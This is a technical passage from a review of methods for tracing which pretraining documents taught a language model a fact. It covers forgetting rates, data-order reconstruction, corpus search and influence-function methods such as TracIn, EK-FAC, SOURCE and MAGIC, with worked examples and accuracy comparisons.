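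In one experiment, researchers cut the learning rate of a 610-million-parameter model to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps. The finished model best retained text it had seen just before the drop. It had less time to forget text from the last 30% of the run, but its updates on that text were too small for it to learn much. The researchers then trained ten models and gave each the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of the run. The model that saw this text just before the drop ended up best at predicting code.

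In the extreme case, the last text in a run has almost no effect. Meta's developers finished training the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model on math practice problems and saw no improvement on the matching test, although a smaller Llama 3 model had improved a great deal. Bergsma and colleagues point out that this phase covered only 40 million tokens, or about three steps, while the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero. A search of the last window could have found thousands of relevant problems that explained almost nothing about what the model knew.

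The recent-window hypothesis is therefore more plausible while the learning rate is high, because the effect of earlier text fades quickly and recent text accounts for more of what the model has learned. Once the rate has fallen, in the final phase of training, the effect of earlier text hardly fades and new text adds little. If a fact first appears in the model during this phase, the developer has reason to search much further back for its source.

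In *Octen-WebGR*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to name the web page that people want when they type a given search query. In tests with up to 32 million pages, what a model retained about a query-page pair depended on how often and how late in training it had seen the pair, not on how many other pairs it held. This suggests that the models forgot old pairs because of the training schedule rather than a lack of capacity. Pretraining is far more varied than this task, so the result is only a loose guide to it.

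### Traces that do not fade

Lesci and colleagues' measurements suggest that larger models keep some of what they gain from a text, whereas the straight-line fits imply that a model eventually loses all of it. On average, the effect of one exposure to a text declined at first, then levelled off about 25,000 steps after the exposure (about 52 billion tokens in Pythia). The smallest model kept no lasting effect, and the lasting effect was stronger in larger models. The zero points above may therefore be too early for large models, which would make the share from the last window smaller still.

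Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that such traces can identify a model. They measured the probability a model assigned to each text in a sample of the training data, and compared these probabilities with the order in which the original model was trained on the texts. In more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, later texts tended to have higher probabilities. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have had a chance of about one in 100 million or less of showing so strong a correlation. The order of the pretraining data was therefore still detectable after fine-tuning on other text.

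A trace detectable across many texts can be too weak to matter for any one of them. The probabilities of individual texts were noisy, and the trend became clear only over a large sample. A correlation over the whole run also doesn't show how far back the traces go, since recent text could produce most of it. The result supports the view that old text keeps some effect, but not that one old document alone could change an answer from wrong to right.

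### Verbatim memory and usable knowledge

Most of these studies measured how well a model predicts the exact text it was trained on. Hazardous knowledge matters when a model can use it to answer questions worded differently from that text, and this ability may build up and fade at a different rate.

Chang and colleagues tested the model on sentences that repeated the passage exactly, sentences that paraphrased it, and sentences that required combining several of its statements. Each exposure to the passage helped most with the exact sentences, less with the paraphrases and least with the combinations. When the model was trained on ten different paraphrases of the passage, the gap between exact and paraphrased sentences almost disappeared. Identical copies produced larger immediate gains, but those gains faded faster, and by the end of the test both kinds of training had left similar gains.

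Answers that required combining sentences usually faded more slowly than exact sentences. For the 7-billion-parameter model in mid-training, after exposure to identical copies, the zero point was about 209 billion tokens for combinations and 105 billion for exact sentences. The order reversed in the late model after exposure to paraphrases, where the zero point was about 250 billion tokens for combinations and more than a trillion for exact sentences. The straight line fitted the combinations less well.

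*Hubble* also separates the two kinds of memory. Wei and colleagues trained some models on paraphrased biographies and others on identical copies. When given only a person's name and asked for details, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies, provided the biographies had appeared many times. But models trained on paraphrases of multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge test failed to answer the original questions. Models trained on another test in multiple-choice form did no better on fill-in-the-blank versions of the same questions, and sometimes did worse.

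A model trained on a fact therefore cannot always answer a question about it, and when the model memorises a passage is a poor guide to when it can use the content. Usable knowledge seems to depend more on training on the same fact stated in different ways. These statements tend to be in different documents, which usually fall in different windows when the training data is shuffled.

### The last straw

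The example of Ada Verlinden, the fictional botanist from Ghent, shows how slow forgetting affects the search for a cause. Suppose each data window holds 1 billion tokens and the model reads one statement of her birthplace near the start of each window. Each statement raises the log-probability of "Ghent" by 1 at its peak. The effect then fades as it does in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, with a decay constant of 0.25 and a zero point rounded to 100 billion tokens. "Ghent" becomes the model's top answer once the total rise reaches 3.2.

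By the end of the tenth window, the newest statement still contributes 0.50, the one before it 0.42, and the oldest 0.25. The total is 3.36, up from 3.11 one checkpoint earlier. The model answers correctly for the first time, so the tenth checkpoint is the acquisition point, and a search of the last window finds the tenth statement.

That statement supplied only 15% of the total. Removing any one of the other nine would also have kept the model below 3.2 at this checkpoint, since even the oldest contributes 0.25 and the margin is only 0.16. If training continues with one statement per window, removing any of the first nine delays the right answer by one window, and removing the tenth delays it by two. The tenth matters somewhat more than each of the others because its effect has had less time to fade. But it gets all the credit only because it came last, and another document would have gotten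 it if the ten had arrived in a different order.

Whether the model keeps the knowledge also depends on the text it is trained on after the acquisition point. If the eleventh window contained no statement, the total would fall back to 3.10 and the model would give the wrong answer again. The tenth checkpoint counts as the acquisition point only because later statements keep the total above 3.2. Retraining over an altered tenth window would not identify the first nine statements or the later ones that preserved the knowledge.

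If the effects in the same example faded as fast as in the small-batch OLMo run, only the last two statements would still contribute after ten windows, and the newest would supply about 75% of the total. That total would be only 0.19, far below 3.2, and the model would never learn where Verlinden was born from one statement per window, however long training lasted. Chang and colleagues use "learnability threshold" for the longest interval at which a model can still accumulate a fact.

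A model that forgets this quickly can learn such a fact only from a burst of statements close together, which will lie just before the acquisition point. Bursts should be uncommon in well-shuffled data. They are more likely where a developer changes the mixture of sources, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they concentrated academic papers in the last stage of training. A recent-window search has the best chance of finding most of the cause soon after such a change, provided the learning rate is still high enough for the new text to have an effect.

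## Reconstructing the recent data and searching it

To search the window before an acquisition point, a developer has to know what text it contained. Training programs usually assemble each batch from stored files during the run and don't keep a copy, so the developer has to recover the text by rebuilding exactly the same batches from those files.

### What a developer has to record

OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading*, a guide to the training software for recent OLMo models, describes the simplest procedure. A program converts the documents to tokens, joins them end to end and cuts the result into sequences of equal length. The training program then shuffles the sequences and deals them out in batches. Repeating this requires several records:

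- The version of the corpus, including the list of files and their order.
- The tokenizer and the sequence length, which decide where the cuts fall. If these or the file list change, a resumed run "would silently produce different batches", according to the documentation of MaxText, Google's training software.
- The random seed for the shuffle and the number of complete passes over the corpus so far, since programs often reshuffle for each pass.
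- The treatment of long documents. OLMo-core can split a document that exceeds the sequence length or discard the excess. If it discards the excess, the corpus contains text that the model never read.
- Any text left out of the loss. MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)* describes a default rule, taken from OLMo-core, that sets the loss to zero for a sequence in which a short run of tokens repeats 32 times or more. The model processes such a sequence but learns nothing from it.
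- Every restart, and the position in the data at which training resumed.

Restarts can change which sequences end up in the same batch. This can happen when a run resumes on a different number of GPUs, the processors that do the training, and each GPU draws on its own share of the data. *Zephon* (Böther, Wills and colleagues, 2026) describes a data loader that keeps the order of the batches the same by dividing the data into lanes that don't depend on the number of GPUs.

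The cuts between sequences also affect the search. If every document has 1,000 tokens and every sequence has 2,048, a cut falls inside about 49% of the documents. After shuffling, the two parts of a document can land in windows far apart. Suppose a biography names Ada Verlinden in its first line and includes the sentence "She was born in Ghent" further down. If a cut separates the two sentences, neither part contains the full fact that Verlinden was born in Ghent. A developer should therefore search the sequences as the model read them, and keep a link from each sequence to its original documents.

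### Which models come with these records

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides 154 checkpoints per model, mostly 1,000 steps apart, and a script that reproduces the data loader, so anyone can print the contents of each batch. Half of the models trained on 300 billion tokens from a deduplicated corpus of about 207 billion, so they began a second pass after about 98,700 steps. After that point, the windows between checkpoints contain only documents that the model had already trained on.

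*OLMo* (2024) describes a release that includes more than 500 checkpoints and tools for showing which text the model trained on at each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports the release of OLMo 2's full training data, code and logs, along with thousands of checkpoints. Such records have to cover each stage of training, because a model can change substantially during a short one. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, then on about 100 billion from a different mixture, then on about 50 billion more to handle longer texts. The model's average math score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during the second stage, which supplied less than 2% of the tokens.

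*OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn, has the most complete release, with the data, every intermediate checkpoint and a program that can repeat any training step on a single ordinary machine and reproduce the published result bit for bit. O'Brien and colleagues released the intermediate checkpoints, data and training configurations for their filtering experiments. They used the same training software as Pythia's developers, so a researcher could probably rebuild the data order by rerunning that software's data loader with the published settings.

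EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, has also published versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differ from the original only in their initial weights. These versions help separate the effect of the data order from chance. If they all learn a fact in the same window, the initial weights probably don't explain the timing.

Published records of training data can be wrong. Kuditipudi and colleagues found an example using their test for traces of the data order. The model pythia-2.8b-deduped was documented as trained on the deduplicated corpus, but the probabilities it gave to training texts fitted the order of the standard corpus. The probability of so strong a fit by chance was about 1 in 10⁶⁰.

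The web page *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes a second check. Its author restarted the model's training from the published initial weights, once on each corpus. In every setup, the standard corpus produced weights slightly closer to the published ones. For a 70-million-parameter model with no sign of a mix-up, the deduplicated corpus came closer, as expected. The author considers the evidence convincing but not conclusive. If the 2.8b model was trained on the standard corpus, anyone who followed the documentation would have searched the wrong text in every window.

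The same page reports damaged checkpoints in the three latest releases of the standard 2.8-billion-parameter model. The files held either one checkpoint repeated throughout or the checkpoints of the deduplicated model. A probe run on the repeated files would give the same result at every step. Data can also change after training. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) found the word "[REMOVED]" in place of some of the scientific papers in an Olmo 3 reproduction data set. A search of the current version could miss a source that the model was trained on.

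Outsiders can't run this kind of search on most leading models, though the developers can search the full data internally. *OLMoTrace* notes that the training corpora of modern models are often proprietary, and Kuditipudi and colleagues cite copyright liability and competition as reasons for secrecy. They suggest that a developer could disclose part of the record, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles. Outsiders could then check claims about the data order, but the disclosure wouldn't help them find a source outside Wikipedia.

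### How much text there is to search

A thousand steps of Pythia training cover 2,097,152,000 tokens, or about 2.1 million documents at 1,000 tokens each. In the web corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered, 8.42% of documents contained at least two terms from a list of specialised biology terms. At that rate, the thousand steps would include about 177,000 such documents. A person who spent one minute on each would need 2,950 hours, or about 17 months of full-time work.

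This example is only illustrative because it combines two corpora. Documents in the web corpus averaged about 1,220 tokens, which would lower the number to about 145,000. Pythia's corpus includes a large collection of biomedical papers, which would raise it.

A developer who can repeat the training can also make the window smaller by saving checkpoints more often. Nadkarni and colleagues restarted the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from a published checkpoint, trained it on the original data and saved a new checkpoint after 150 steps instead of 1,000. A 150-step window in the Pythia example would leave about 26,500 documents with biology terms. But they found that repeated runs over identical data gave somewhat different results, probably because of how the work is spread over GPUs. A fact that appears at one checkpoint in the original run may appear slightly earlier or later in the repeat.

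### Searching for exact words

The simplest search looks for a fixed string, such as "Verlinden was born in Ghent". Nadkarni and colleagues searched their windows this way, using a command in WIMBD, a set of tools for analysing large text collections.

Infini-gram, a search engine for very large corpora, speeds up repeated searches by sorting the text in advance. It lists every position in the corpus, ordered by the text that begins there, as a dictionary orders words. All the places where a phrase occurs are then next to each other in the list, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list that could contain them. This takes about 31 halvings for a window of 2.1 billion tokens and about 42 for a corpus of 4.6 trillion.

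OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer instead of a phrase chosen in advance. It uses infini-gram to find the longest passages of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps those made up of the rarest words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then sorts the documents by how well they match the question and answer as a whole. For answers averaging 458 tokens, finding and retrieving the matches in 3.2 billion documents took about 4.5 seconds.

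Two features limit OLMoTrace's use for tracing. If a passage occurs in more than ten documents, OLMoTrace picks ten at random, so it may leave out the one in the window. It also searches the whole corpus, regardless of training step. Kuditipudi and colleagues built an index for Pythia that links each phrase to the batches containing it. The index took 1.4 terabytes of disk space. With an index like that, a developer could see when each match appeared in training.

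Exact matching misses any rewording. A search for "Verlinden was born in Ghent" won't find "Verlinden, a native of Ghent", or a Dutch biography that spells the city "Gent". A model's wording isn't a reliable guide to its source either. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that it completed 74.4% of test sequences word for word, even though it had never read them in that exact form.

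A looser search requires only that two terms, such as "Verlinden" and "Ghent", occur in the same document. This catches many rewordings, but it also catches a report that Verlinden once gave a lecture in Ghent. The number of matches grows quickly as the condition loosens. For roughly 365 facts in one of Nadkarni and colleagues' windows, 4.7% of documents contained both terms of at least one fact, and 35% contained either term.

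### Ranking documents by keywords

BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with a query, so it doesn't need a fixed phrase. Nadkarni and colleagues used each question together with its right answer as the query. For every word in the query, BM25 multiplies the word's rarity by a measure of how often the document uses it, and then adds up the results:

score = Σ rarity(w) × n(w) × (k + 1) / (n(w) + k × L)

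Here n(w) is the number of times word w appears in the document. L equals 1 for a document of average length and is higher for longer ones, which keeps them from scoring well just because they contain more words. The constant k controls how quickly further appearances of a word stop adding to the score. With k at 1.2, a common choice, and a document of average length, one appearance multiplies the rarity by 1, two by about 1.4 and ten by about 2. The multiplier stays below 2.2 however often the word appears.

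Suppose that 20 of the 2.1 million documents in a window contain "Verlinden" and 400,000 contain "born". The standard formula gives "Verlinden" a rarity of 11.5 and "born" a rarity of 1.7. Among documents of average length, one that contains "Verlinden" once will outrank one that contains "born" any number of times but not "Verlinden".

BM25 works well when a fact involves a rare name, but less well for general principles stated in everyday words. One test question asked what increases when someone squeezes an air-filled party balloon (the answer is its density). The documents BM25 found included a description of a homemade musical instrument with a balloon that the player squeezes. BM25 also can't match a query to synonyms or translations that share no words with it.

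### Searching by meaning

Embedding retrieval is meant to solve this problem. A neural network turns the query and each document into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The program then returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. This can find a paraphrase that shares no words with the query and, if the network is multilingual, a translation.

In practice, embedding search can do worse than keyword search. Nadkarni and colleagues found that BM25 retrieved more relevant documents than Dense Passage Retriever, an embedding method, on all four data sets. One likely reason is that a single vector for a whole document preserves its general topic better than a name or number mentioned once. Dense Passage Retriever dates from 2020, so the comparison doesn't show that newer embedding methods would also do worse.

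A classifier or language model can examine the documents more carefully. A classifier trained to recognise a topic, such as the one in O'Brien and colleagues' filter, can narrow a window to documents about hazardous biology, but it doesn't show which of them answer a given question. A language model can be asked which ones do. Nadkarni and colleagues gave GPT-5 the 20 best matches for each question, or 20 random matches where the search produced no ranking. Depending on the data set and search method, GPT-5 judged that 9.8% to 61.3% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and that 39.8% to 91.8% were at least on the same topic.

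Those judgments contain errors too. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with GPT-5 only moderately (a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One question asked what herpetologists study, and the right answer was reptiles and amphibians. GPT-5 accepted a careers page whose quoted passage says they study "reptiles and snakes".

Nadkarni and colleagues considered GPT-5 too expensive to run over a whole window. Judging all 2.1 million documents against each of the 868 robust WMDP-Bio questions would take about 1.8 billion judgments, whereas judging 20 documents per question would take 17,360. A cheaper search therefore has to choose those documents, and GPT-5 can't judge any that the search misses. Checking a random sample of the remaining documents would reveal little, because if five documents in the window state a fact, a sample of 10,000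 has only about a 2% chance of including one. A better check is to add known paraphrases and translations to a copy of the window and count how many the search finds.

Even a perfect judge that read one document at a time would miss facts spread over several texts, as in the pyramid example, because no single text answers the question.

### What a match shows

A match shows that the knowledge was available to the model in that window, but not that the model learned it there. *OLMoTrace* likewise warns readers not to interpret its results as causes of the model's answer.

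Matches also turn up by chance. A full Pythia run has 143 windows of 1,000 steps. If twenty documents that state a fact are scattered at random through the run, any given window has about a 13% chance of containing at least one. For 868 such facts, a search of the window before each acquisition point would find a source for about 113, even if the timing of acquisition were unrelated to the data. If a thousand documents state the fact, almost every window will contain at least one.

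A developer should therefore run the same search on other windows. If the window before the acquisition point has seven statements of a fact and most earlier windows also have about seven, the search gives no reason to single out that window. If earlier windows have one or none, the recent text is much more likely to be the source.

How researchers choose facts also matters. Nadkarni and colleagues studied only facts for which they had found matching documents in the window just before the model learned them. That makes sense for testing whether those documents matter, but it leaves out the facts for which the search found nothing, where the recent-window hypothesis is most likely to fail.

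## Computing influence scores for documents

An influence score estimates the effect of removing a document from training. Unlike a text search ranking, it depends on the model. Every method below compares the gradient of the question's loss with that of the document's loss, but the methods differ in how they account for the rest of training.

### From removal to a formula

As before, E(z) is the change in the question's loss f when training leaves out document z. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted a method from statistics that estimates this effect without retraining. It estimates how f would change if z counted slightly more or less in training, then extrapolates to leaving z out.

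Let L(z, θ) be the loss on document z, J(θ) the average loss over all N training documents, and θ* the weights that minimise J. Now give z an extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 0 gives the original model. Setting it to −1/N cancels z's share of the average, which removes the document. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

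Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ*, which describes how the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by −1/N gives the change in the weights, and multiplying that by the gradient of f gives the change in the question's loss:

E(z) ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The last factor shows how strongly the document affects the weights, and in which direction. H⁻¹ converts this into how far the weights move. They move further in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, because moving that way raises the loss on the other documents less. The first gradient shows how much this movement affects the model's answer to the question.

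The derivation assumes that θ* is a true minimum and that H has an inverse. Koh and Liang guarantee both by assuming that the loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. For a simple digit classifier, their estimates closely matched the results of removing single examples and retraining.

Language models meet neither condition. Many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, so H may have directions with no curvature, in which case it has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so H can have directions with negative curvature, where the formula gives the wrong sign.

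Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replaced H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation of H that never has negative curvature, and λ is a small positive number, called damping, that adds some curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible, but the score now estimates how the model would respond to more or less weight on the document if a penalty kept the model's parameters and predictions close to their current values. Grosse and colleagues checked their approximations against this modified target and left open how well it describes real training.

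### Two examples and one weight

A model with a single weight θ shows why the order of training examples matters. Suppose θ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5. The loss on an example is half the squared distance between θ and the example's target, so each step moves θ halfway to the target. Example A has target 2 and example B has target 0. For simplicity, f is the final value of θ instead of a loss.

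If the model trains on A and then B, θ rises from 0 to 1 and then falls to 0.5. If it trains on B first, θ stays at 0 and then rises to 1. Without A, θ stays at 0 in either order. Removing A therefore lowers the final value by 0.5 if A came first and by 1 if A came last.

The influence function starts from the joint optimum, θ* = 1, where the average loss on A and B is lowest. The curvature H is 1, and the gradient of A's loss is 1 − 2 = −1. With two examples,

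E(A) ≈ ½ × 1 × (−1) = −0.5

The formula does not depend on when the model trained on A, so the estimate is a drop of 0.5 in both orders. This estimate is correct for the first order only by coincidence.

The estimate would also be wrong for a model trained to the optimum, where removing A moves θ from 1 to 0. This second error occurs because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in A's weight, and A is half of the training data. With a million similar examples, the error would be about one part in a million. More data would not reduce the first error, which is the important one for the recent-window hypothesis.

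### Gradient similarity

TracIn avoids the Hessian altogether. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, defined a document's influence as the total fall in the question's loss at the steps that used the document. A step on z moves the weights by −η ∇L(z, θ), so the question's loss falls by about η ∇f · ∇L. This dot product is positive when a step that improves the model on the document also improves it on the question. In practice, TracIn adds up these products over saved checkpoints:

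TracIn(z) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇f(θᵢ) · ∇L(z, θᵢ)

TracIn needs several training checkpoints, the learning rate at each, and one gradient per document per checkpoint. On a small digit classifier, its estimate of the change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change.

The sum treats the document as if the model had trained on it near every checkpoint. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage, since another run would use the training documents in a different order. A developer who wants to explain one run could instead use only the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

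TracIn also doesn't account for how later training changes a document's effect. In the one-weight example, A's step raises θ from 0 to 1 in both orders, so A's TracIn score is 1 even when B's step then undoes half of the change. Using only the final checkpoint gives A a score of 0.75 if it came first and 0.5 if it came last, even though A has a larger effect when it comes last. A's gradient is smaller in that case because the model has just trained on A.

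However, TracIn handles repeated facts better than removal does. Removing one of the twenty statements of Ada Verlinden's birthplace may have no effect, but TracIn still assigns influence to each statement that lowered the loss when the model trained on it.

Storing the gradients is a problem for large models. A gradient contains one number per weight, so for a model with 6.9 billion weights it takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The gradients for a window of 2.1 million documents would fill 29 petabytes.

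TrackStar compresses them. Chang and colleagues, the team behind the one-step influence test, process the gradients of the document and the question in the same way:

1. Divide each number in the gradient by √V, where V is the optimiser's running average of that number's square. This keeps a few weights with very large gradients from dominating.
2. Multiply the result by a random matrix P that reduces it to 65,536 numbers while roughly preserving dot products.
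3. Multiply by R^(−½), where R records which gradient directions are common in the training data and in the test questions. This reduces the weight of directions that the questions share, such as their template.
4. Scale the result to length 1, so that documents with unusually large gradients don't rank highly for every question.

In symbols,

g(z) = R^(−½) P (∇L(z) / √V)

score(z, q) = g(z) · g(q) / (‖g(z)‖ ‖g(q)‖)

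Both vectors contain R^(−½), so their product contains R⁻¹, a small substitute for H⁻¹. The method needs one checkpoint with the optimiser's averages and one pass over the documents. At two bytes per number, the compressed gradients for 2.1 million documents would take up about 275 gigabytes, and a developer could reuse them for any later question. Chang and colleagues scored all 365 million documents in a 160-billion-token corpus for an 8-billion-parameter model.

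The last step matters at this scale. TRAK, which lacks it, was fairly good at picking out sentences that state a fact from about 300 distractors, but almost never found them among 19.6 million sentences. The drawback is that the scores, which are similarities between −1 and 1, can only rank documents. They don't show how much the loss would change.

### Curvature from the final weights

K-FAC and EK-FAC stay closer to the original formula by approximating the curvature matrix in full-sized layers. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, the full matrix would have about 48 billion billion entries. K-FAC first treats the layers as independent, which leaves one smaller matrix per layer. In a layer with M inputs and P outputs, the gradient at each token is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs a and the gradient s at its outputs. K-FAC then assumes that these two vectors are statistically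 independent:

G for one layer = average of (aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ) ≈ (average of aaᵀ) ⊗ (average of ssᵀ) = A ⊗ S

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole other matrix. To apply the inverse to a gradient, a program only has to invert A and S separately. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the full matrix has about 4.5 quadrillion entries, while A and S together have about 285 million.

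EK-FAC corrects part of the error. It keeps the directions that K-FAC finds (the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S) but measures how much the gradients actually vary along each one. This takes only one extra number per weight. The program can then apply damping by simply adding λ to each of these numbers.

Both methods need only the final weights and a sample of text to estimate the matrices. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as an older iterative method that can take thousands of steps for each question. They applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion weights, but calculated influence only through the MLP layers, which are one part of each block of the network.

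The program computes the matrices only once, but it has to recompute the document gradients for each new batch of queries, because EK-FAC doesn't compress them and they are usually too large to store. Grosse and colleagues therefore searched only a fraction of the pretraining data. They also tried choosing candidates with a keyword filter, much as BM25 does. Such a filter can exclude important documents. For one query to the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential texts were related to it in theme but shared few of its words.

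Faster software has since made these calculations more practical. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that scaled several attribution methods to models with 110 billion weights on four GPUs. The library saves computing resources partly by keeping the vectors a and s separate until a calculation needs their product.

### Differentiating through the run

Unrolled differentiation replaces the imaginary optimum with the steps that the training program actually took. If the model trained on document z at step k, in a batch of size B, removing the document changes the final weights by about

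(η_k / B) × (I − η_{T−1} H_{T−1}) × … × (I − η_{k+1} H_{k+1}) × ∇L(z, θ_k)

The gradient on the right gives the document's direct effect at step k. Each later step multiplies that effect by a factor that depends on the learning rate and the curvature of that step's batch. The coefficients of Bergsma and colleagues have the same form, with weight decay in place of curvature. In the one-weight example, the formula correctly gives 0.5 × 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 if A came first and 0.5 × (−2) = −1 if it came last.

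An exact calculation, called unrolling, has to work backwards through every training step, and storing all the intermediate weights would take far too much space. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the largest model to which anyone had applied exact unrolling had about 300,000 weights.

Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. For a segment of K steps with average learning rate η, the share of an earlier change that survives in a direction with curvature h is

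exp(−η K h)

If ηK is 1, a direction with curvature 3 keeps 5% of the change and one with curvature 0.1 keeps 90%. The effect of a document within its own segment, in the same direction, is

(1/N) × (1 − exp(−η K h)) / h × (average gradient)

SOURCE multiplies this by the share that survives each later segment. If the whole run is one long segment, the exponential is close to zero and the expression reduces to the influence function.

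SOURCE needs several checkpoints and repeats the EK-FAC calculation at each one. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and three segments, so it took about six times as much compute as EK-FAC. A faster version averages the weights within each segment and runs the calculation once per segment. In two tests with networks trained for only three passes over the data, ordinary influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best.

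SOURCE estimates a document's average effect over positions within a segment, so it doesn't require the exact step at which the model trained on the document. If both examples in the one-weight model were in the same segment, the average over the two orders would be 0.75. To separate recent text from older text, a developer would therefore have to make the recent window its own segment.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, made the exact calculation feasible for much larger models. MAGIC gives every training example an adjustable weight, initially 1, and computes the derivative of the question's loss with respect to each of these weights. After training, it works backwards:

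1. Compute how sensitive the question's loss is to the final state, which includes the model's weights and the optimiser's averages.
2. Load the state and batch from the previous step.
3. Compute how the loss would change if each example in that batch had counted slightly more or less.
4. Update the sensitivity so that it refers to the earlier state, then repeat from step 2.

MAGIC saves a few training states and recomputes the others. Recomputing them requires a replayable run, in which the same data, order and starting weights always give the same result. Nadkarni and colleagues' repeated runs would not meet this condition because they differed slightly on identical data.

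The calculation takes about 3 to 5 times as much computation as the training, and a developer has to repeat it for every question. *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), offers a version that needs less computation but more disk space. The space needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of training steps. For the 131,000 steps implied by the earlier example run, that would mean saving about 360 states of the model. With a common 32-bit optimiser, each state of a model with 6.9 billion weights takes up about 83 gigabytes, so the full set would need about 30 terabytes.

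A search limited to one window would take much less compute. The developer could start from the checkpoint before the window and calculate influence only for the text in the window. If the window is 1/500 of the run, this takes about 0.6% to 1% of the compute used to train the whole model. But it doesn't score earlier documents, so it can't show whether they contributed more.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the examples' weights must cause only small changes in the derivative. Many standard training setups don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it often helps to train for a few hundred steps first and calculate influence only for the data after that. Even in a smooth run, the derivative gives a straight-line approximation, which becomes less accurate as more data is removed.

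### Measuring accuracy

The usual measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers choose many random subsets of the training data, retrain a model on each, and measure its loss on a question. They also predict each loss by adding up the influence scores of the examples left out. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two lists:

LDS = rank correlation of (predicted loss for S₁, …, Sₙ) with (measured loss for S₁, …, Sₙ)

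They then average the result over many questions. A score of 1 means the method ranks all the subsets correctly, and 0 means its ranking is no better than chance.

Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They used 50 test passages and 400 retrained models:

| Method | What it needs | LDS | Linear correlation |
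|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | A replayable run | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints | 0.387 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC | Final weights | 0.257 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | Final weights and optimiser averages | 0.184 | 0.206 |

The methods that follow the training run more closely did better, and the gap between MAGIC and SOURCE is very large. Part of that gap may come from the setup, which follows Ilyas and Engstrom in fixing the data order and all other random choices. MAGIC predicts the effect on that particular run, whereas SOURCE estimates an average over possible runs. TrackStar was at a further disadvantage because, unlike EK-FAC, it used heavily compressed gradients.

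A method with a low LDS can still be useful for finding suspect documents. The score averages over random subsets, most of which change the loss only slightly, while a developer mainly needs the most influential documents near the top of the list. Even a high LDS doesn't guarantee good predictions of the effect of removing every document on one topic, which is a much less random change. The comparison also covers a short fine-tuning run, a far easier case than pretraining.

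The best choice also depends on the number of questions. MAGIC needs twice as much compute when the number of questions doubles. TrackStar uses most of its compute in the first pass over the documents, so it needs less compute per question as the number of questions grows.

### Choosing the question

An influence score estimates a document's effect on a quantity f, which the developer chooses. The obvious choice is the loss on one correct answer, which identifies documents relevant to that particular fact. But the wording of the query can affect the scores. Grosse and colleagues found that training texts had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. A text that says "Ghent was the birthplace of Ada Verlinden" may therefore get a low score for the query "Ada Verlinden was born in". Scoring several versions of the query would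 show how much the ranking depends on the wording.

A developer can also average the loss over a whole benchmark. With MAGIC, computing influence scores separately for 868 questions would take roughly 2,600 to 4,300 times as much compute as training, while computing them for the average loss takes the same compute as for a single question. Quirke and colleagues averaged the loss over the robust subset of WMDP-Bio in an experiment on biosecurity knowledge.

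Averaging the change in loss over all questions can give a low score to a document that matters for only one fact. If a document lowers the loss on one of the 868 questions by 0.868 and has no effect on the others, it lowers the average by 0.001. A document that teaches the multiple-choice format and lowers every loss by 0.01 would score ten times as high.

A contrast between right and wrong answers helps remove such general effects:

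f = log p(wrong answer) − log p(right answer)

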